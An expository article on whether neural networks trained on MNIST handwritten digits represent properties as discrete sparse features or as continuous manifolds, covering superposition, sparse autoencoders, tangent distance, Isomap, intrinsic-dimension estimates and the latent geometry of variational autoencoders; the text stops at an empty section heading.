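# Discrete features or continuous manifolds: what digit-image models such as MNIST show about learned representations

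## The two descriptions and the terms they need

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, one list per layer, and computes its output from them. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work, disagree about how best to describe what those numbers represent. Some describe many separate features, such as "contains a loop" or "is a 7", each absent from most inputs. Others describe smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds, on which an input's position reflects properties such as how far a digit leans and how thick its strokes are.

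The choice of description affects which tools researchers use and how they interpret the results. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point out that people often apply sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for extracting features, on the unstated assumption that concepts are independent straight directions. They add that growing evidence places many concepts on low-dimensional manifolds instead. It is hard to tell which description fits a large language model, because nobody can list in advance what varies in a text. Small images of handwritten digits are easier to study because anyone can see what varies in them.

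### MNIST

MNIST ("modified NIST") consists of 70,000 greyscale images of single handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image measures 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel has an ink value from 0 to 255, so an image is a list of 784 numbers. The digits came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had collected one set from Census Bureau employees and another from high-school students. The employees wrote much more neatly, so LeCun, Cortes and Burges mixed the two sets in equal parts, as they explain in *THE MNIST DATABASE*. They also made sure that no writer appeared in both the training and test sets. They scaled every digit to fit a 20 by 20 box and put its centre of mass in the middle of the frame, which removes most differences in size and position before training. They prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000. The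 other 50,000 were lost until Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them in *Cold Case*.

After this tidying, a digit's identity still comes in ten kinds, and its style still varies by degrees. Castro, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Morpho-MNIST*, turned the style into measurements: stroke length, stroke thickness, slant, width and height. Their slant is an angle,

α = arctan(−S₁₂ / S₂₂),

where S₂₂ is the vertical spread of the ink and S₁₂ measures how far the ink drifts sideways from row to row. A positive angle means that the digit leans forward. For thickness they enlarge the image fourfold, reduce the stroke to its centre line, and double the average distance from that line to the edge of the ink. Loops, which they do not measure, sit awkwardly between kind and degree: a 2 either has a loop at its foot or lacks one, but a loop can be of any size.

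Slant can substantially affect how accurately a model classifies digits. LeCun and colleagues report test errors with and without straightening each digit first. Straightening cut the error of a linear classifier from 12.0 to 8.4 percent, and that of a small network with 300 hidden units from 4.7 to 1.6 percent. Reducing variation in slant, a continuous property with no bearing on the label, therefore eliminated about two thirds of the network's errors.

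### Points, directions and manifolds

A *representation* is the list of numbers (activations) that a network computes for an input at a given layer. If the layer has 100 units, the list is a point in a 100-dimensional space. A *direction* in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the units. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers disagree about whether features take the form of directions, regions or surfaces.

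A *manifold* is a smooth curve or surface, possibly bent, on which the representations of a continuously varying property lie. Its *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and its *embedding dimension* is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains it. A wire ring has intrinsic dimension one, because a single angle locates any point, and embedding dimension two, because it lies in a plane. Stretching the same wire into a coil raises its embedding dimension to three.

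Even raw images can have a low intrinsic dimension while spanning many pixel dimensions. If a 7 is tilted slowly from left to right, one number, the angle, identifies every image in the series, so the intrinsic dimension is one. But a pixel near the stroke darkens as the stroke arrives and lightens after it passes, and different pixels do so at different moments. The series therefore forms a curve that bends through many of the 784 pixel dimensions. Averaging a left-leaning 7 with a right-leaning one, pixel by pixel, produces two faint, overlapping 7s instead of an upright one.

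### Features as directions

The discrete description rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states compactly: a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of associated vectors. In symbols,

x = Σ zᵢdᵢ,

where x is the representation, dᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i, and zᵢ is the strength of that feature in the input at hand. The discrete view adds that for any one input nearly all the zᵢ are zero.

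Only the map from features to activations has to be linear. Elhage, Hume and colleagues stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input; a network may need several layers to establish that an image contains a loop. They expect networks to represent features as directions because linear maps make up most of a network's arithmetic, so a later layer can read off a direction with one weighted sum.

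A layer of 100 units has room for 100 features if their directions are perpendicular. In *superposition*, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a small network. Its input was a list of feature values z, each zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list to fewer numbers, x = Wz, and was trained to recover it as ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W are the directions dᵢ, so Wz is the weighted sum above. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When the features were rare enough, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

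A small calculation shows why rarity matters. Suppose the five directions have length one and stand 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is on, at full strength, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31, and the two far directions read −0.81. A bias of −0.31 followed by the ReLU sets the four false readings to zero and leaves the true one at 0.69 instead of 1. If the first and third features are on together, each lowers the other's reading to 0.19, and the bias and ReLU then set both to zero. The second feature, which is off, ends up at 0.31 after the bias. Superposition works only if such collisions are rare. Elhage and colleagues left open how far these small networks resemble real ones.

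If a real network does store features this way, nobody knows the directions beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to find them. It computes the strengths zᵢ from x and rebuilds x from a large learned dictionary of directions, or *atoms*. Training minimises, over many representations,

‖x − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active atoms, which drives most of the zᵢ to zero. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Designers usually fix the length of each atom at one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty just by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the strengths.

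### Features as surfaces

The manifold description has a different formula,

x = f(θ),

where θ is a short list of continuous numbers, such as slant and thickness, and f is smooth: a small change in θ moves x a little, without jumps or sharp corners. Digit identity needs some provision. One can give each digit its own surface, f₇ for the 7s and f₄ for the 4s, or allow a single surface on which a 4 with a closing gap passes gradually into a 9.

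A made-up representation of a 7 shows how the two formulas relate. Let the slant θ run from −30° (leaning left) to 30° (leaning right), and let the network place these 7s on a half circle:

x = d₇ + cos(3θ)·u + sin(3θ)·v,

with d₇, u and v perpendicular and of length one. This is a manifold of intrinsic dimension one and embedding dimension two. A 7 that leans 20° to the right lies at d₇ + 0.50u + 0.87v.

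The same point has a discrete description. Call d₇ the atom for "seven", u the atom for "upright", v the atom for "leaning right" and −v the atom for "leaning left". The slanted 7 is then "seven" at strength 1, "upright" at 0.50 and "leaning right" at 0.87, with every other atom in the dictionary at zero. These atoms reproduce the whole half circle without error:

| Slant | "upright" | "leaning right" | "leaning left" |
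|---|---|---|---|
| −30° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −20° | 0.50 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 30° | 0 | 1 | 0 |

So a perfect reconstruction from a few atoms at a time cannot show that the features are discrete. The list of atoms omits the constraint between them, so it allows "upright" and "leaning right" to both be at full strength. No 7 occupies that point, and the formula with θ rules it out.

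The penalty in the training objective adds to this problem. Describing the 20° slant with two atoms gives a penalty of 0.50 + 0.87 = 1.37, while an extra atom pointing exactly at that slant would give a penalty of 1. A larger dictionary can therefore lower the penalty by tiling the curve, that is, covering it with many atoms that each describe one stretch.

### What "discrete" can mean

Part of the quarrel is verbal, because people use "discrete" for at least three things.

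A unit or atom can be discrete, in that it is off for most inputs and on for the rest, without being binary. The features in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, for example, are zero most of the time but can take any value up to 1 when present.

A variable can be discrete in the sense that it has a finite set of values, such as the ten digits or the seven days of the week. This does not determine the shape of its representation. A network could place the seven days at points on a smooth circle, or give each day its own direction.

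An output can also be discrete in the sense that it changes abruptly. As the gap at the top of a 4 gradually closes, a classifier's answer at some point switches to 9, even though every activation inside the network may have changed gradually. A sudden switch in the output is therefore poor evidence that the network contains on/off units.

The shape of the data, the shape of the representation and what the network uses are also three separate things. Images of a gradually tilting 7 form a continuous curve before any network processes them. A network built from the usual parts is a continuous function, so it maps this curve to a continuous curve of representations, even if it is untrained and its weights are random. Finding such a curve in a digit model is therefore uninformative by itself, but becomes informative when the network has straightened the curve, bent it further or collapsed it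 to a point.

Even then, the later layers may not use it. Researchers usually check this by altering the representation and watching the output, but *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* distinguishes a property that researchers can manipulate to change a model's behaviour from a true primitive of its computation. Its author knows of definite examples of such primitives only in toy models trained on algorithmic tasks.

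### Positions between the extremes

Few researchers hold either description in its pure form. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, distinguished two versions of the linear hypothesis. The weak version holds that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong version holds that all or the vast majority are. Smith thought the weak version well supported but the strong one much more speculative, because however many features are confirmed to be directions, the rest may work differently. He also warned against treating a longer list of atoms as a better explanation. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, six atoms describe it correctly, but an oversized dictionary may hold nine, one for each coloured shape. At the extreme,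 a dictionary could hold one atom for every data point.

Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, with Adam Jermyn as editor, took a different view in the July 2024 issue of the company's *Circuits Updates*. Olah wrote that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah kept only the second claim, which requires that different features combine by addition and that a feature grow or shrink in intensity by scaling.

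A multidimensional feature can meet both demands. Scaling turns each point of its manifold into a ray from zero, with the angle representing the meaning and the distance representing the intensity. The half circle of slants above would qualify, because shrinking its radius makes the slant register more faintly without changing which slant each angle represents. Olah described such a feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. Olah also suggested that if a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, this is evidence that the days of the week are more naturally described as one continuous feature than as seven separate ones.

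Dmitry Vaintrob's version, in the short post *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression* (2025), gives each feature its own low-dimensional flat subspace. The subspaces form a discrete list, but the data within each one are continuous and more or less smooth. The network processes the subspaces separately or in small groups, generally in nonlinear ways. This is a much weaker assumption than the one sparse autoencoders make, which is that features are one-dimensional, and Vaintrob thinks almost all engineers believe some form of it.

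Olah took the geometric view in an early blog post, *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014). In May 2025, users of the website Hacker News discussed *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), an essay that built on that post, and Olah joined in. Olah reported that a decade of trying had yielded little from topology and much more from the linear representation hypothesis. When a commenter objected that some image generators seem to model manifolds explicitly, Olah replied that linear representations "aren't necessarily in tension with the manifold hypothesis". Olah added that many superposed features sum to something close to a Gaussian distribution, the bell-shaped cloud that such generators assume. If so, a smooth cloud of points is weak evidence against discrete features.

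Only two questions remain in dispute. The first is whether the strong linear hypothesis holds. The second is whether a curve or a set of atoms better describes what the network does with a property that varies by degrees.

### Four tests

*Interpolating between inputs* means producing the images between two digits and tracking how the representation changes. On the feature view, if slant has a single direction, the representation should move in a straight line as a 7 tilts. Between a 4 and a 9, some features should fade to zero while others switch on, each at its own point. On the manifold view, the path should bend gradually, with no such switching points. The in-between images have to look like real digits, and blending pixels just overlays one digit on the other. Researchers therefore either tilt the image itself or use a generative model's *latent code*, the short list of numbers from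 which it generates an image, and generate images from the codes between those of the two digits.

The manifold view implies that a few coordinates can locate a representation, even if the surface curves through many dimensions. A low intrinsic dimension is also compatible with the discrete view: if only five features are active in an input, and small changes to the input alter only their strengths, the representation can move in only five ways. A more informative case is a property that visibly has one degree of freedom, such as slant, but whose representations do not fit on a straight line. This gap between intrinsic and embedding dimension indicates curvature, which a single direction cannot produce.

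To see how a unit responds to a continuous property such as slant, one can measure the slant of many 7s with the formula of Castro and colleagues and plot the unit's activation against it. A unit devoted to forward slant should stay at zero up to some threshold and then climb, and a unit for "seven" should give a flat line. Units that tile a manifold should give overlapping humps, each peaking at a different slant. In the table above, "upright" has a hump and "leaning right" a climb. One unit's curve can therefore fit either a discrete feature or a manifold, so the whole set of units has to go on the same plot.

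*Steering* means deliberately changing a representation to see how the output changes. If a feature is a direction, adding more of that direction should steadily strengthen the effect, and the same direction should work from any starting point. If the feature is a curve, moving in a straight line takes the representation off the curve. For example, the midpoint between the 7 that leans 30° left and the 7 that leans 30° right is d₇, because the two slants cancel, but the actual upright 7 is at d₇ + u.

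Researchers have already steered along curves in larger models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues moved a language model's internal state around a circle while it did arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, and the answers changed as predicted. In *the world inside neural networks*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire fitted a curve to a model's representations of a car at different places on a hill. Moving the representation along the curve moved the car smoothly up and down the slope in the model's predicted image. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so a steering test has to make large moves to distinguish the two predictions.

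## Images of a single digit as a smooth surface

A smooth surface in a digit model's representations may come from the images themselves, so this section starts with the shape that those images form. Research on that shape began with the practical problem of telling whether two handwritten digits are alike.

### Flat patches around a digit

Euclidean distance, the usual measure of how much two images differ, compares them pixel by pixel, so small changes in angle or thickness can easily make two images of the same digit far apart. *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* (Simard, Le Cun and Denker, 1993) gives the example of a 9 that is closer to a certain 4 than to another 9, although the two 9s differ mainly in rotation and thickness.

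Their remedy builds on the bent curve that an image P traces through pixel space as it rotates. If P can change in n ways at once, the curve becomes a surface of at most n dimensions. That surface has no simple formula, but close to P it is almost flat. Each small step of rotation near P therefore changes the pixels in nearly the same way, and this pattern of changes is a *tangent vector*. One can compute it by rotating the image a little and subtracting the original. Adding different amounts of several tangent vectors to P gives a flat patch that touches the true surface at P.

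The *tangent distance* between two images E and P is the distance between their patches:

D(E, P) = min ‖(E + L_E a) − (P + L_P b)‖².

The columns of L_E and L_P are the tangent vectors of the two images. The lists a and b set how much of each change to apply, and the minimum is over all a and b. Suppose E and P differ by 3 units along the tangent vector for rotating E, and by 1 unit at right angles to every tangent vector. Their squared Euclidean distance is 9 + 1 = 10, but their tangent distance is 1. Because the patches are flat, finding the minimum is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve directly.

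Another advantage of the flat patches over the true surface is that tangent distance changes little under small rotations only. A 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9, so a distance unaffected by any rotation would not separate the two. When Simard and colleagues slid a 16 by 16 pixel image of a 3 sideways, its Euclidean distance from the original rose at once, while the tangent distance stayed very small for shifts of up to two pixels.

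They allowed seven changes: horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, scaling, two kinds of shearing or squeezing, and a change of line thickness. To classify a digit, they found the most similar stored example and copied its label. On digits from US Postal Service envelopes, with 9,709 stored examples and 2,007 test images, this rule's error rate was 5.9 percent with Euclidean distance and 2.6 percent with tangent distance. Their best neural network had an error rate of 3.3 percent, and two members of the group who labelled the test set by hand disagreed on 2.5 percent of the images. Without the thickness change, the error rate with tangent distance rose to 3.3 percent.

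So a flat patch is a useful approximation for small changes that leave a digit the same digit. But the researchers chose the seven changes themselves. They also blurred the images slightly, because a sharp-edged pixel image does not change smoothly as it rotates. A patch around one image does not show whether all the patches join into a single surface.

### A map of the 2s

Joining the patches was the aim of Isomap, a method that Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000), in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, introduced for laying out curved data on a flat map. Their standard illustration is a sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll. Two points on neighbouring turns of the roll are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet, and a good map should show them far apart. Isomap does this in three steps:

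1. It links each image to every other image within a fixed distance, or alternatively to its K nearest neighbours. Over such short hops, the straight-line distance is a good approximation to the distance along the surface.
2. For every pair of images, it finds the shortest route through the links and adds up the hops. The total estimates the distance along the surface.
3. It gives each image a position on a map with few dimensions, chosen so that straight-line distances on the map match the route lengths as closely as possible.

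Tenenbaum and colleagues first checked the method on 698 computer-generated pictures of a face that varied only in pose and lighting. The map's three axes correlated at 0.99 with left-right pose, 0.90 with up-down pose and 0.92 with lighting direction. They then mapped 1,000 handwritten 2s from MNIST, using tangent distance to measure the hops. The first axis tracked the loop at the foot of the 2, and the second tracked the arch at the top. Straight lines across the map gave natural-looking series of 2s.

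The 2s change gradually along the loop axis, from plain 2s to 2s with a large loop. Slant and thickness are not main axes, presumably because tangent distance already discounts small changes in both.

The map is weaker evidence for a smooth surface than it may appear. Isomap gives every dataset continuous coordinates, even if the data don't lie on a smooth surface, and nobody knows the true coordinates of the 2s. Tenenbaum and colleagues wrote that handwritten digits lack "a clear manifold geometry". They did not expect the 2s to have the same number of dimensions everywhere, and the map supports this. Several thin tendrils stick out from the main mass of points, each a series of 2s with an increasingly exaggerated extra stroke or ornament. Such an ornament nearly fits the definition of a discrete feature, since most 2s lack it and the rest have it to varying degrees. A set of images can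 therefore vary smoothly throughout and still have parts that fit the discrete description.

### Counting the dimensions

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004) estimates the number of dimensions in data from the distances between neighbouring points. When the radius of a small ball around one data point doubles, the ball holds about twice as many points if the data lie on a curve, four times as many if they lie on a surface, and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. In high dimensions, most of the points in a ball therefore lie near its edge, at almost equal distances from the centre.

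To turn this into a formula, Levina and Bickel assume that the data are equally dense throughout the ball and that points turn up at random as it grows. The expected number of points within radius t is then proportional to tᵐ, where m is the intrinsic dimension. The value of m that makes the observed distances most probable is

m̂ₖ(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log(Tₖ / Tⱼ) ]⁻¹,

where Tⱼ is the distance from the image x to its j-th nearest neighbour and the sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1. Under the same assumptions the logarithms average about 1/m, which is why the formula inverts their mean.

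Suppose an image's four nearest neighbours (k = 4) lie at distances 2.0, 2.5, 2.8 and 3.0. The logarithms of 3.0/2.0, 3.0/2.5 and 3.0/2.8 are 0.405, 0.182 and 0.069. Their mean is 0.219, so the estimated dimension is 1/0.219 = 4.6. For a second image with neighbours at 2.7, 2.8, 2.9 and 3.0, the estimate rises to 14.4 because the distances are closer together.

The last step, combining the estimates from the individual images, can also be done in more than one way. Levina and Bickel average them, which here gives 9.5. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, use a later correction that averages the inverses and then inverts the result, which gives 6.9. Levina and Bickel also note that dividing by k − 2 instead of k − 1 removes a bias. This makes little difference with many neighbours, but here it would lower the first image's estimate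 from 4.6 to 3.0.

For MNIST as a whole, Pope and colleagues obtained estimates of 7, 11, 12 and 13 dimensions with k set to 3, 5, 10 and 20, and 7, 15 and 25 with three other estimators. Later work has added to the spread. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) lists published values of 9 and at most 10, and an autoencoder that reconstructed the digits accurately from five numbers. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on the same 6,742 images of the digit 1. Six gave values between 7.9 and 13.0, one gave 15.4 and one gave 84.7.

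The best reason to trust the lower values is a test on artificial 1s that Hein and Audibert reported in 2005 in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation of Submanifolds in Rd*. They drew the 1s at MNIST's resolution and varied them in up to five known ways: horizontal shift, vertical shift, rotation, thickness and a small line at the bottom. Three estimators, one of them new, recovered the number of variations to within one. On the real 1s, they gave 7 or 8. Hein and Audibert thought 8 reasonable because a real 1 can also vary in the length of its main stroke and in the length and angle of its upper stroke.

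### Why the estimates disagree

A different method gives much larger numbers. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. Given a slightly noisy image, the network computes an arrow pointing in the direction that makes the image more probable. Close to a smooth surface, the arrows point towards it at right angles. The method makes thousands of slightly noisy copies of one image and counts the directions in which their arrows have almost no component. Those directions run along the surface, so their number is its dimension. For a curve winding through 100 dimensions, this method correctly gave 1, while a method that looks for flat subspaces gave 98.

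*Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that, on MNIST, a diffusion-model method gives an intrinsic dimension of 66 for the 1s and 152 for the 9s, and that maximum-likelihood estimates are far too low. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) closely followed the same approach but obtained values between 66 and 120 for the ten digits, so the two papers disagree on the 9s.

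Part of the disagreement comes from scale. A line drawn with a shaky hand looks one-dimensional from a distance and two-dimensional close up. At a small enough scale, any finite dataset looks like isolated points, with dimension zero. In the nearest-neighbour formula, k sets the scale, and Pope's estimates rise as k increases. The diffusion method works at a much smaller scale, using tiny disturbances of a single image. It probably counts slight changes of grey along the edge of a stroke, which are small compared with the distance between neighbouring real digits.

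Curvature and noise can also look alike in a small sample. Hein and Audibert tested a curve that oscillates 150 times as it goes round a circle. With 400 sample points, their method found the correct dimension, 1, in only 15 of 90 trials; with 600 points, it succeeded in 86. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* that, as the sample grows without limit, their new estimator approaches the true dimension of a smooth manifold almost regardless of how the data are spread over it. For samples of realistic size, they still have to calibrate the estimator on simulated data.

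Too few samples also make nearest-neighbour estimates too low when the true dimension is high. Pope and colleagues measured this with 10,000 pictures of dogs from an image generator, choosing how many of its inputs varied. With k = 10, the estimates were 11.1 for 8 free inputs, 18.2 for 16, 32.1 for 64 and 31.7 for 128. The estimates for 64 and 128 were almost the same, but both were well above MNIST's 12. So were the estimates for small colour photographs with added 256-dimensional noise, which were between 20 and 28. Underestimation alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 12 and 66 or more.

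Some of the outliers are easier to discount. The estimator that gave 84.7 for the 1s in the 2025 survey also gave 25.7 for the face pictures, which have three known degrees of freedom. The autoencoder's figure of five is the smallest number of values that suffices for an acceptable copy, which is a looser standard. Roughly 8 to 14 dimensions seems the best supported range for differences large enough to distinguish one writer's digit from another's. The diffusion estimates suggest many more dimensions at a finer scale.

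### One surface or several

A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but an 8 seems to have more ways to vary than a 1. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) proposed instead that images lie on several separate surfaces of different dimensions, and conjectured that these surfaces correspond roughly to the labels. Any 2 could plausibly be changed gradually into any other 2 while remaining a 2 throughout, but changing it into an 8 would probably produce images along the way that are neither a 2 nor an 8.

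The test for gaps relies on a limitation of image generators that turn random numbers into pictures. These generators are continuous, so if the random numbers come from one connected set, the generated images also form a connected set. A single generator trained on separate surfaces must therefore produce some images in the gaps between them, but ten generators, one per digit, do not have to.

Brown and colleagues compared the two arrangements with the same total amount of computation. They scored the results by FID, a standard measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, on which lower is better. They did this for two kinds of generative autoencoder, the Wasserstein and the variational:

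| Training on MNIST | Wasserstein | Variational |
|---|---|---|
| One generator for all digits | 19.1 | 110.7 |
| Ten generators, images split at random | 23.7 | 155.4 |
| Ten generators, one per digit | 13.5 | 81.5 |
| Ten generators, one per cluster found without labels | 11.4 | 84.9 |

Using ten generators instead of one helps when the split keeps similar images together. The random split shows that the gain does not come from having more parameters in total. The link to digit identity is less clear, because clusters that an algorithm found without the labels (last row) did about as well as a split by digit.

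Brown and colleagues call disconnected surfaces the simplest explanation. The scores would also fit surfaces joined by thin bridges of ambiguous images, such as the occasional 4 with a nearly closed top that could pass for a 9. In either case, a generator that handles only 4s has an easier task. No finite set of images can establish that nothing lies between two digits, and Brown and colleagues allow that some classes may overlap, possibly the 1s and 7s.

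The evidence for different dimensions is firmer. Brown and colleagues applied the maximum-likelihood formula to each digit separately and charted a wide range of values. To rule out chance, they repeated the estimates on random subsets of 1,000 images per digit, and the results varied much less between subsets than between digits. Hein and Audibert had found a similar unevenness 17 years earlier. Their own estimator gave these dimensions:

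| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 12 | 8 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 14 | 12 |

The two comparison estimators differed from these values by at most one. The diffusion estimates differ in magnitude, but they are also much lower for the 1s than for the 9s.

Unequal dimensions rule out a single manifold in the strict sense, but not a connected set that is thicker in some places than in others, like the map of the 2s with its tendrils. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the union of manifolds does not cover that case, since it assigns one dimension to each connected piece. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) still relies on their study as its evidence that image classes occupy separate surfaces. In practice, the separation seems to matter more than the dimensions. In a further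 MNIST experiment with a two-stage generator, training one model per digit cut the FID from 119.7 to 76.9. Matching the size of each model's latent code to its digit's estimated dimension then cut it only to 74.5.

A trained network need not preserve any of this geometry. Once a classifier has identified a 7, the slant no longer matters, so the network could shrink the whole surface of 7s almost to a point. A generator whose latent codes form one connected cloud must instead join the digits together, even if real handwriting leaves gaps between them.

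## A variational autoencoder's continuous map of the digits

An autoencoder trains two networks together. The encoder compresses an image into a latent code of a few numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code. If training rewards only accurate copies, it doesn't determine what the decoder produces from codes between those of the training images. Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the variational autoencoder in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Its training fills in those gaps, so that almost every code near the centre of the space decodes to something like a digit.

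### How noise and a penalty fill the code space

For each coordinate of the code, the encoder outputs a centre μ and a spread σ. The decoder then receives a random point near the centre,

z = μ + σε,

where ε is fresh noise from a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each image therefore occupies a small cloud of codes instead of a single point. For every image x, training minimises

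−log p(x | z) + ½ Σ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²).

The first term is the reconstruction error. For MNIST, the decoder gives each pixel a probability of being ink, and p(x | z) is the probability that these values assign to the actual image. The second term, summed over the coordinates j, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a penalty that grows as the image's cloud departs from a standard Gaussian.

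In one coordinate, a cloud with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has no penalty, but if every image had that cloud, the codes would carry no information. A cloud with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 has a penalty of 3.8. Increasing μ to 10 raises the penalty to 51.8, which keeps the clouds close to zero. Reducing σ to 0.01 instead raises it to 6.1, and the penalty grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so no cloud can shrink to a point. If the code has two coordinates, 60,000 clouds have to fit in a small area around zero. Many of them overlap, and the decoder is trained on nearly all of that area.

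### The grid of digits

When a code has only two numbers, one can draw the whole map. Kingma and Welling took evenly spaced positions on a square, converted them to codes using the percentiles of the Gaussian, and decoded each one. Each picture in the grid therefore represents an equal share of the Gaussian's probability. Neighboring pictures are evenly spaced in the grid, but their codes are further apart near the edge than near the center. The step from the 50th to the 55th percentile covers 0.13 units, while the step from the 90th to the 95th covers 0.36.

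The handwritten digits in such a grid change gradually in every direction. Neighbouring pictures of the same digit differ slightly in slant, width or thickness. From the 4s to the 9s, the open top of the 4 closes. From a 1 to a 7, a bar grows at the top of the 1. The new stroke usually starts as a grey smudge and darkens.

The smudge comes from averaging. Where the clouds of two images overlap, the code no longer identifies the image, and the output with the smallest squared error is an average of the two, weighted by how likely each is. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, worked this out for an idealised case with two equally common digits, one image of each, and a single code coordinate. If the 4's cloud has its centre at −m, the 9's cloud has its centre at m, and both have spread s, the 9's share of the average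 at the point z is

1 / (1 + exp(−2mz / s²)).

With m = 0.95 and s = 0.32, the 9's share is 50 percent at z = 0, 72 percent at 0.05 and 98 percent at 0.2. Neither digit's share exceeds 90 percent in the band between −0.12 and 0.12, whose width is about an eighth of the distance between the two centres. Kalinin calls this band a wall and finds that it covers 5 to 15 percent of the distance over a wide range of penalty strengths. Weakening the penalty makes the wall thinner but never removes it. A strong enough penalty merges the two clouds, so the code no longer distinguishes the digits.

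Ten regions on a plane cannot all touch one another, so a straight path between two digits often crosses the region of a third. When Kalinin computed the best layout for the average images of the ten digits, similar-looking digits tended to share a border. This helps the grid look convincing, because an average of a 4 and a 9 of similar shape still passes for a digit, while an average of a 0 and a 1 does not.

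### Why in-between images are unavoidable

Brown and colleagues' comparison of one generator with ten relied on the fact that a single continuous generator cannot keep separate groups of images apart. The proof applies to any continuous decoder. Suppose that every real 4 is at least a distance D from every real 9. A path through code space connects a code that decodes to a 4 with one that decodes to a 9. Along this path, the decoded image's distance from the group of 4s changes without jumps from zero to at least D, so it must equal D/2 at some point. The image at that point is D/2 from the 4s and at least D/2 from the 9s, so it belongs to neither group.

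The same holds for every path, so the codes of in-between images form an unbroken barrier between the two regions. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proves that a generator of this kind must produce images outside the data with nonzero probability. The barrier can be thin, however. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) points out that a generator can reduce the volume of these unreal images but not eliminate them.

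The minimum width of the gap between the codes for 4s and the codes for 9s depends on how steeply the decoder's output changes. Suppose the decoder stretches distances by at most a factor of L, so that two codes one unit apart give images at most L apart. Images of a 4 and a 9 are at least D apart, so their codes are at least D/L apart, and the gap is at least that wide everywhere.

As an example, let D be 6, and let random codes from a standard Gaussian produce 4s and 9s equally often. The corridor that catches the fewest random codes is then a straight strip through the centre of the cloud:

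| Greatest stretch, L | Corridor width, at least | Share of in-between images, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 24% |
| 20 | 0.30 | 12% |
| 40 | 0.15 | 6% |
| 240 | 0.025 | 1% |

Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, proved a bound of this kind and extended it to many groups. As the number of groups grows, the corridors take up more of the space. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, showed that variational autoencoders face the same limit. They also noted that it conflicts with keeping L small, which engineers often do to stabilize training. Diffusion models did not show this limit in their experiments.

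Tanielian and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. By their measure, 91.2 percent of the generated digits fell close to real ones. They then ranked the digits by how strongly the generator stretched distances at each code. The digits with the most stretching included ambiguous shapes between a 0 and a 6, as the theory predicts for a corridor. Discarding the fifth with the most stretching raised the share of realistic digits to 93.3 percent. That fifth therefore contained about two fifths of the bad images, so corridors probably explain many of the failures but not all.

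The argument assumes that real digits form separate groups, which the MNIST evidence supports but does not prove. Every continuous decoder connects the 4s to the 9s, so the smooth transition between them in the grid is not evidence that digit identity is a matter of degree.

### Gaps and rings in the map

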